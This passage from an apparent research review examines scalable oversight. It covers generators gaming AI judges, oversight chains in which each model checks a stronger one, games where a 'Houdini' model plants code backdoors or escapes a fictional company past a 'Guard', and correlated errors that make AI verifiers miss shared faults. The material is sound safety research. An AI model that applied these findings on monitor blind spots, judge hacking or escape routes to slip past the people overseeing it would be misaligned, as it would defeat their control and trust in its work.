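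Picking solutions by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy on programming questions, and adding a critique reversed the decline. But choosing the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks (programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs). According to a follow-up comment on the study, extra critiques helped more when the judge's scores were averaged over them than when the critic picked the strongest.

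A critique can lead the judge to the right verdict and still contain an error. In one programming question, a walker moves at random between neighbouring points on a network until it has visited all of them. For a line of three points, starting in the middle, a proposed formula gives an average of 6 steps. The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. One critique calculated 6, agreed with the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A stronger critique correctly rejected the formula but gave the right answer as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, although the judge missed its arithmetic error.

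Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator, after untrained critics did no better than the judge alone in their preliminary runs. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the generator improves | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Picking from a fixed set of solutions |
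| Room for improvement at the start | Large | Small until the researchers limited the model's reasoning | Large, because they chose hard questions |
| Length of a critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect on the judge | Verdicts stay accurate for longer | More correct solutions rejected | Less overfitting to the judge on two of three tasks |

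Picking from a fixed set can't produce a trick the generator never tried, or spread a trick from one question to the next. A fixed critic may be good enough under this mild pressure and then fail against a generator that has had hundreds of training steps to learn to get past it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a stronger critic might help only with more optimization. The looser limit on critiques could also explain why Wells and colleagues saw more judge hacking by the critic, since Kenton and colleagues saw it too before they imposed word limits. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time in the same experiment.

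### The judge's quality or the capability gap

Developers also want to predict how badly a generator will hack a given judge. One view is that the damage depends on the capability gap between them, so a judge that is safe today becomes less safe each time the generator improves. The other view is that the damage depends mainly on the judge's quality, so a good judge might keep working with stronger generators.

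Weakening the judge sped up hacking in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The cause could be the judge's lower quality or its weaker position relative to the generator, since weakening the judge changes both. Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing pairings. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B generator than the 7B judge was ahead of the 1.5B generator, so if the gap were the cause, hacking should have taken at least as long in the first pairing. Instead, the judge's false acceptance rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps in the first pairing and 90 in the second, which favours the judge's quality as the explanation.

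The results across all 12 pairings are less clear. Wang measured a judge's quality by how often it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one (AUC). Judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69), while the gap correlated more weakly with how deeply a judge was fooled (−0.30). But the 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data don't establish that quality is the better predictor. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon hacking began.

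The experiment's design also makes it hard to separate the gap from the judge's quality. Wang converted the judge's AUC and the generator's accuracy to log-odds, then subtracted the second from the first to get the gap. With only two generators, the gap is the judge's quality minus one of two constants, so the two measures largely rise and fall together. Only one of the judges was smaller than its generator, and it solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). The experiment therefore didn't test a judge clearly weaker than its generator, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight. A better test would train many generators against the same judge, including some far more capable than the judge.

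Older evidence suggests that overoptimization depends more on the judge's quality than on the generator's size. Gao and colleagues found that a generator with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and that larger reward models were harder to exploit. But Huang and colleagues (2026), cited by Wang, found that generators still hack more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially those fine-tuned for verification.

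Comparing judges only before training can also give a developer little warning that one will hold up much better than the others. Before training, Wang's three largest judges, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had AUCs of 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83 on the 0.5B generator's answers. By the end of training, the first judge's false acceptance rate had risen 37% of the way to its maximum, the second's 67% and the third's 85%.

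## Chains of oversight, in which each model checks a stronger one

If a generator is too capable for the available judge, developers could try to close the gap in steps. People first check a model that is only slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust that model, it helps them check a stronger one, which then helps with the next. This approach, called recursive oversight, could let people supervise systems far beyond their own ability, provided that their trust is justified at every step.

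### Four ways to pass trust upward

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which Zhang and colleagues describe as building a training signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones. A person breaks a question that is too hard for her into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round.

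Suppose the model starts with questions that would take a person ten minutes, and every question splits into six parts. After one round of training, the model can answer questions that would take a person an hour, and after three rounds, questions that would take 36 hours. This works only for questions that split up well, and an error in one answer can spread to every answer built on it.

Recursive reward modeling applies a similar idea to judging. In the version described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), people first judge work they can evaluate unaided. Developers train a reward model on these judgments and use it to train assistants. The assistants then help people judge harder work, and those judgments are used to train a reward model for the next generation of assistants. For example, one assistant could summarize the plot of a long novel for a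 human judge while another checks the grammar. Helping to evaluate the work has to be easier than producing it, or the assistants would be as hard to train as the system they help to check.

Critiques can also form a chain, in which one model answers a question, other models criticize the answer, and further models criticize those critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that each level is easier to judge than the one below it. For instance, a critique of a long proof already points to the steps that matter.

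The most general form is nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

### How small risks add up

A chain fails if any of its links fails. If each link holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a five-link chain holds with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. Under the same assumption of independence, a ten-link chain holds with probability of about 0.35 if each link holds with probability 0.90. For a ten-link chain to hold with probability 0.95, each link would need to hold with probability of about 0.995.

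The risk also accumulates if developers have to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues consider a case where any single failure means losing control permanently. If each round has a 5% chance of failure, developers will more likely than not have lost control after 14 rounds.

These calculations change if the links tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where all five links fail together or not at all, the chain holds with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.77. If no two links ever fail together, the probability is 0.75. Correlation therefore makes a chain safer when the reliability of each link is fixed.

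However, correlation also makes failures harder to repair, because a later model is less likely to notice an earlier model's mistake if it would have made the same one. In a chain of ten links that each have a 0.90 probability of holding, finding and fixing 80% of failures before the next hand-over raises that probability to 0.98. The chance that the whole chain holds then rises from 35% to 82%.

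### Oversight as a game with ratings

To estimate how reliable a link is, Engels and colleagues treat it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They rate both players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points above its opponent should therefore win ten games out of 11.

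The researchers had language models play against each other and gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The expected relationship between a model's general ability and its rating at a game has three parts. Below some level of ability, the model can't play the game at all, so its rating is flat. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line with ability. The rating eventually levels off because, as with a perfect tic-tac-toe player, greater ability no longer improves play. This pattern roughly appeared when models wrote programs that played a simple counting game against each other.

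Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight with the best number of links would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher than the first Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | Guards improve faster than Houdinis | 13.5% |
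| Debate | A judge picks the right side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Houdinis improve faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The other three figures suggest that oversight would usually fail.

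All four estimates depend on extending the fitted lines well past the data. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won at most about half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked. Guards caught working backdoors from stronger models at least as often as those from weaker models. The Houdinis' advantage might therefore stop growing once models can write a working backdoor nearly every time.

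The games are also simplified. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the Houdini only had to describe an escape. The Houdinis cheated because their prompts told them to, and a model with its own reasons to cheat might behave differently. Engels and colleagues tested only single links and calculated the results for longer chains. They assumed that a Houdini becomes trustworthy once the Guard wins. But catching a backdoor doesn't make the model that wrote it honest, so a real chain would need a way to correct the model before promoting it.

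### Choosing the number of links

Smaller steps make each link safer, but they also make the chain longer. Engels and colleagues' model can show which effect wins. Suppose that ratings in the game rise one point for every point of general ability, and a Guard has an advantage of a points over an equally capable Houdini. If the total gap in general ability is g and the chain has n equal steps, the chance that every link holds is

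[1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

With a gap of 1,000 points and an advantage of 600, the results are as follows.

| Number of links | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Going from one link to five helps a great deal, because a single Guard has little chance against a Houdini so much more capable than itself. Beyond about six links, adding more makes the chain less safe. In this example, the Guard wins only 97% of the time even against an equally capable Houdini, so every link has at least a 3% chance of failing, however small the step.

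The Guard's advantage matters more than the number of links. Without any advantage, a Guard loses at least half of its games, and adding links lowers the chance that oversight succeeds. Across a 400-point gap, for example, oversight would succeed 9% of the time with one link and 6% of the time with two. If the game is instead very hard for Houdinis, the best number of links is about one for every 174 points of the gap.

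In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of links rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two links were best for some gaps, but one was best for large gaps because the Houdinis' ratings rose faster than the Guards'. A developer would therefore need to measure how both sides improve on the actual task before deciding how to divide the gap.

### What single links have achieved

In early experiments, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even large models seemed to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques.

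OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that, on code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

Weak-to-strong generalization tests a different kind of link, in which a stronger model trains on labels produced by a weaker one. Researchers hope the labels bring out what the stronger model already knows, so that it does better than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of the gap between the two models this recovers. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on true labels, a student that scores 70% with the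 teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

On a set of 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted its teacher. When models had to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, a task that developers use to train reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

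This method is limited by what the student model already knows. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the method's success to pre-training, which gives the strong student a good enough starting point to overcome its teacher's biases. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weak models.

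### Experiments with several links

Researchers have run a few chains with more than one link, mostly to measure accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a chain against a model that was trying to defeat it.

Burns and colleagues built a chain by placing two medium-sized models between the weakest and the strongest. On chess puzzles, where a single large step had worked badly, the three smaller steps clearly improved the results. In preliminary tests, the same approach helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. On those tasks, a larger difference in size between teacher and student hadn't reduced the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

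Two studies placed an intermediate model between a weak teacher and a strong student. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), the extra step gave the strong model some protection against losing accuracy, but it still picked up too many of its teacher's faults. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) came closest of these experiments to testing honesty. It also measured deception, and found consistently lower scores with an intermediate model. A likely reason is that the intermediate model knew about some cases that the weak one didn't, which left the strong model fewer opportunities to deceive its supervisor.

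*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a more recent chain of Qwen models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the previous model's moves in chess puzzles, but only on moves that passed a filter, a small neural network that estimated from that model's internal activity whether a move was correct. The smallest model solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, yet 95% of the moves the filter kept were correct.

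| How the 14B model learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels, one step from the 0.6B model | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered labels, chain | 39.1% |
| Correct answers from the dataset | 40.0% |
| Filtered labels, one step from the 0.6B model | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels, chain | 48.2% |

The chain added four points with the filter and one point without it, so most of the improvement came from choosing which labels to trust. Students trained on the filtered labels did better than students trained on the answers the dataset marked as correct. The filter favoured easier puzzles, which especially helped the smaller students, and some of the moves the dataset marked as wrong were strong.

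The filter had to be trained on puzzles with known answers, so this chain didn't rely on AI verdicts alone. Filters also worked less well when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied them to a different kind of task. The results are encouraging for developers who have known answers to similar problems, but they provide little evidence about work that nobody can check.

Wen and colleagues tested several levels of critique, though without a stronger model at each level. In one experiment, which used only human participants, each critic saw two answers or two critiques from the level below, along with any earlier work these were based on, and then gave an answer. On 64 mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% one level higher. On an English test, it rose from 49% to 67% over the same levels. The top level also did slightly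 better than majority votes that took a similar amount of work, but it beat the level below by only two mathematics questions and four English ones.

The results were less consistent when people judged critiques by AI models. Participants who were worse than the models at answering the questions could still improve on the models' answers after reading them. But adding the third level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of four tests. When AI models did all the critiquing, they mostly failed to improve on their own first answers. This is a problem for long chains, where people would have to rely on AI critics for most of the levels.

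### When an early flaw reaches every later link

A chain can also fail because a flaw in an early model passes to all the models after it, even if no later step malfunctions. If the first overseer approves of a subtle kind of dishonesty, the next model may learn that dishonesty is acceptable and then reward it in its successor.

Experiments with single links provide some evidence that errors can pass from one model to the next. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match its teacher can inherit persistent errors even when it has plenty of data. In Wen and colleagues' tests of AI critics on hard questions, a critic that saw two wrong answers or critiques gave the right answer only 1–14% of the time. It was right about half the time when only one of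 the two was right.

A teacher can pass on misalignment even without writing any of the training examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it, but the misalignment still spread. The teacher scored every word or word fragment. A verifier that only accepts or rejects finished work gives far less detailed feedback, so it may pass on less misalignment.

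Flaws passed from one model to the next don't necessarily grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or misalignment, then trained each generation on text from the one before. When every generation started from the same original model, the traits usually faded or stayed about the same. In one set of 270 runs, a trait grew stronger in only 12. But traits could grow reliably when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs.

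Roe and colleagues find their results mostly reassuring, but a flaw can spoil a chain of oversight without growing, and in some of their runs a trait lasted for at least 20 generations. Their models didn't oversee one another or become more capable, so a real chain might behave differently.

Defenders of recursive oversight can reply that people could add their own checks along the chain and repair a flaw before it reaches later links. In the earlier example of ten links, each with a 0.90 chance of success, a single human check after the fifth link would raise the whole chain's chance of success from 35% to 54% if it caught and repaired 80% of failures up to that point.

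However, people are least able to check the later links. If they can check each of the first five but none of the last five, the chance of success is only 53%. Even perfect checks on the first five could not raise it above 59%, because the unchecked half would still fail 41% of the time. Checks on the later links would have to rely on problems with known answers, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter does, or on tests that stay easy to judge however capable the model becomes.

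*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a system that helps choose its successors could relax the standards they have to meet, so people would have to check earlier guarantees again after each revision. Researchers don't yet know how well safeguards survive a long series of such changes. Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

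## Why AI verifiers share the mistakes of the systems they check

In the baseline count, the verifier catches 90 of the 100 faulty pieces. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 contain errors the verifier also tends to make, such as a common misunderstanding of how a software library works. The verifier still reports every fault it finds, but it finds only 10% of those 40 and 90% of the other 60.

| | Faulty pieces | Caught | Accepted |
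|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the verifier is prone to | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Other errors | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 42 |

Now 42 faulty pieces pass instead of 10, and the faulty share of accepted work is 4.7% instead of 1.2%.

A developer could easily miss this. If she tests the verifier by planting 100 ordinary bugs in sound programs, it will catch about 90, because few planted bugs resemble the mistakes that the generator and verifier share. The verifier also now accepts 897 pieces instead of 865, and if she trusts the 90% figure, she will wrongly conclude that the generator has improved and that only 0.7% of accepted work is faulty. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that a test of a verifier has to use the generator's own errors. Somebody must first do the work that delegation was supposed to save, by finding those errors without relying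 on the verifier.

### Measuring how alike two models are

The damage from shared mistakes depends on error correlation, which is how much more often two models err on the same cases than chance would predict. Raw agreement is a poor measure of it because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two models with independent errors that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If each is right only 50% of the time, the figure drops to 50%.

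Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 50 that they both get wrong. They are both right on 850, so they agree on 90% of the questions, and k is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

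Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses in this measure. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their alternative for multiple-choice questions, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the same form:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, then

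c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1).

The second term assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options, A and B.

| Right answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.7, B 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| B | A 0.8, B 0.2 | A 0.6, B 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

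The models have an average chance of 0.61 of giving the same answer. Each model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.55, so c_exp is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495 = 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models prefer A both times.

### Judges score similar models higher

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges are lenient towards models that resemble them. Nine judges graded 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the reference answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, so the researchers could measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

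The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is harmless, because a good judge should give higher scores to accurate models, which also tend to resemble it. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

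Earlier studies had found self-preference, in which a model rates its own output too highly. Goel and colleagues call the wider tendency to favor output from similar models affinity bias, after recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by stopping models from grading themselves.

Shared errors alone can produce this bias, even when style plays no part. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's multiple-choice answers, which have no style, as the key for grading other models. The judge therefore marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

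*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether AI verifiers favor their own answers to questions about medical images. Each verifier received only wrong answers and wasn't told which model had produced them. Verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general.

### Students learn more from dissimilar teachers

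Similarity also matters when one model's labels train another. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with four small teachers and three larger students on 15 language tasks. The more alike the teacher and student were at the start, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Controlling for differences in accuracy between teacher and student reduced the correlation to −0.35, which was still significant.

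On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. To test whether the teachers' labels had taught the students anything new or only brought out what they already knew, Goel and colleagues trained a second copy of each student on the true answers. On test questions that this copy got wrong, students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42% correctly when the teacher was right and about 12% when the teacher was wrong too. So the teachers did pass on new knowledge, and a teacher that makes the same mistakes as its student has less to pass on.

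### Errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues are most worried by their finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend appeared on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions and held in all 14 subjects of the larger set.

Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards.

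| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models guessed among wrong options | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | Not available | +7.6 points |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

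On Helm, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered far more to the overlap in models' errors than a shared developer did, so switching to another company's model would remove only a small part of that overlap. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and again the models that agreed best with human ratings had the most similar errors.

Choosing a verifier from a different company doesn't guarantee that it is a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

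### Measurements on 2026 models

Most of those models are now old, but the overlap persists in newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), frontier models picked the better response in each of 400 pairs with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges with 92% accuracy would both misjudge about 6 pairs in 1,000 if their errors were unrelated, but about 48 if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

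The researchers also tested three Gemini models. Across all six judges, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models, so using another company's judge did not make errors more independent. Errors by five small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier judges. But the small judges were right just 66% of the time on a task where guessing would score 50%. Part of the drop in correlation also comes from this difference in error rates, which limits the possible correlation between two such judges to about 0.5.

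These figures compare judges with each other. They don't directly show how often one of these models would miss a fault in another's work, which is what a developer needs to know.

Smaller studies of other recent models had mostly similar results. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. With Claude Opus 4.7, the count was 6 out of 12, too few for statistical significance. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 also agreed on false statements more often than expected by chance.

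*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, suggests that the most capable models needn't be the most alike on every kind of work. Claude and Gemini performed best on its 62 tasks, and their deviations had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among a cluster of weaker models. The study compared how far each model deviated on each task, not whether two models made the same mistake, so its results don't strictly conflict with the earlier findings.

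### Hard questions, wrong keys and tempting answers

Models can appear to share mistakes for reasons that have little to do with how developers built them. One reason is that some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models answer 800 easy questions correctly and each independently miss a random half of 200 hard ones. Each gets 100 wrong, 50 of those errors coincide, and error consistency is 0.44, as in the earlier example. Software engineers have known about this effect for decades. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that independent teams make correlated mistakes, which Eckhardt and Lee modeled as the result of inputs that are hard for everyone.

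Goel and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both checked whether question difficulty explains the shared mistakes. When Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly, similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between frontier judges stayed at 0.47. These checks count against difficulty as the main explanation, but they can't rule it out. Hossain and colleagues based their measure of difficulty on the results of the small open-weight judges, and the pairs that are hard for those judges may not be the ones that are hard for a frontier model.

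Stronger generators may also make errors that are harder for any verifier to catch. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier and varied the size of the Qwen model solving school mathematics problems. The verifier missed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest generator and 55% of those from one with 14 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to subtler errors, which the two models need not share. The 42 faulty pieces in the count would pass under either explanation, but the remedy would differ. A verifier with different weaknesses helps with shared misconceptions, while subtle errors require a more capable verifier or more time.

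Flawed answer keys are a more serious problem for the frontier results. If the key is wrong and two judges are right, both get marked wrong on the same item. This matters most for accurate judges, because they make few real errors. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and two judges get all of those pairs right but disagree with the key on 8% of pairs overall. Even if their real errors are unrelated, the correlation between their measured errors would be about 0.36. With nearly 5% of labels wrong, it would reach the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues reported.

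A test for label noise flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed, going from 0.21 to 0.23. But the reported result is for judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. The test provides little reassurance about judges that are wrong on only 8%.

Wrong answers also differ in how tempting they are. A weak model may guess among three wrong options, while a strong one rules out two and errs only by choosing the one that is nearly right. If one option attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest, two unrelated models will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also affects CAPA because it assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly. In *Do Large Language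 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive.

Tempting errors are still dangerous for someone relying on a verifier, because they are the ones it most needs to reject. The objection does weaken the claim that models are converging on the same mistakes. It also makes the exact percentages hard to apply to code or proofs, where the model has no list of wrong answers to choose from.

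### What might make models err alike

Researchers have several plausible explanations for shared mistakes but have tested few of them by experiment.

| Suspected cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Plausible, but none of these studies varied the data while keeping the rest of the model the same |
| Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output | None of these studies tested it; Goel and colleagues tried to limit its influence by comparing models from different developers |
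| Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests | Similarity rises more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models than among base models, but this compares existing models |
| Reinforcement learning on preferences | In a controlled experiment on three small models, Hossain and colleagues saw the average correlation fall slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15 |
| Architecture | Models with a shared architecture err more alike, but they often share a base model and its training data too |

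Instruction tuning seems to have a large effect in the few model pairs for which Goel and colleagues report figures. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. The companies may have used similar instruction data, but much else also changes when a developer turns a base model into an assistant.

Goel and colleagues also compared these models with a version of Falcon built on Mamba, an alternative to the standard transformer design. They concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Yet the instruction-tuned Mamba model was less similar to Llama than the Falcon transformer was (0.07 versus 0.17), so a different architecture may still reduce similarity. To establish the cause, researchers would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel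 and colleagues consider an open problem.

### When a different model helps

A second model can still catch some faults when its errors are correlated with the first model's. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as generators and verifiers on nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the baseline count, the gain is 98.8% − 90% = 8.8 points, and with shared errors it falls to 5.3 points.

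Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Models better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Self-checking may add little partly because some models already do it while they work. Qwen3 models reconsidered their reasoning in 96% of their outputs, so the remaining errors were ones they had already failed to notice.

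A second model can be useful without giving a verdict at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let one model answer a question and measured how much the answer surprised another. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B reads the answer and assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

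exp(−average log probability of each token in the answer),

where a token is a word or part of a word. If the second model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the score is 4, and a higher score means more surprise.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. When Qwen2.5-7B read answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, the score reached 90%, while OLMo-7B's own uncertainty reached 50%. The size of the capability gap made no clear difference on this test, so a verifier may not need to be stronger than the generator. Asking the second model directly whether an answer was correct worked much less well.

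The advantage varied by task. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a supporting text, its own perplexity was a better sign of errors (89%) than Qwen's surprise (77%). A verifier from a different model family wasn't always better. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B was slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B at spotting errors by the smaller Llama-1B (82% against 79%). None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and if errors grow more alike with capability, the signal may be weaker between frontier models.

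Disagreement also exposes only the errors that the second model doesn't share. In the count, it could help with the 60 ordinary faults, but probably not with the other 40 if the verifier accepts them as correct.

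## How much a pool of verifiers adds

If one verifier misses 42 of the 100 faulty pieces in the count, a developer may hope to catch the rest by adding more verifiers and combining their verdicts into one. Verifiers used this way form a verification pool, which researchers usually call a panel or jury. Suppose she adds a second verifier with the same weakness and rejects any piece that either of them objects to. Of the 42 missed pieces, 36 contain errors that both verifiers are prone to. The second verifier catches 10% of those and 90% of the other six, so 33 still get through. A second verifier that caught 90% of every kind of fault would let only four through.

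### Condorcet's jury theorem

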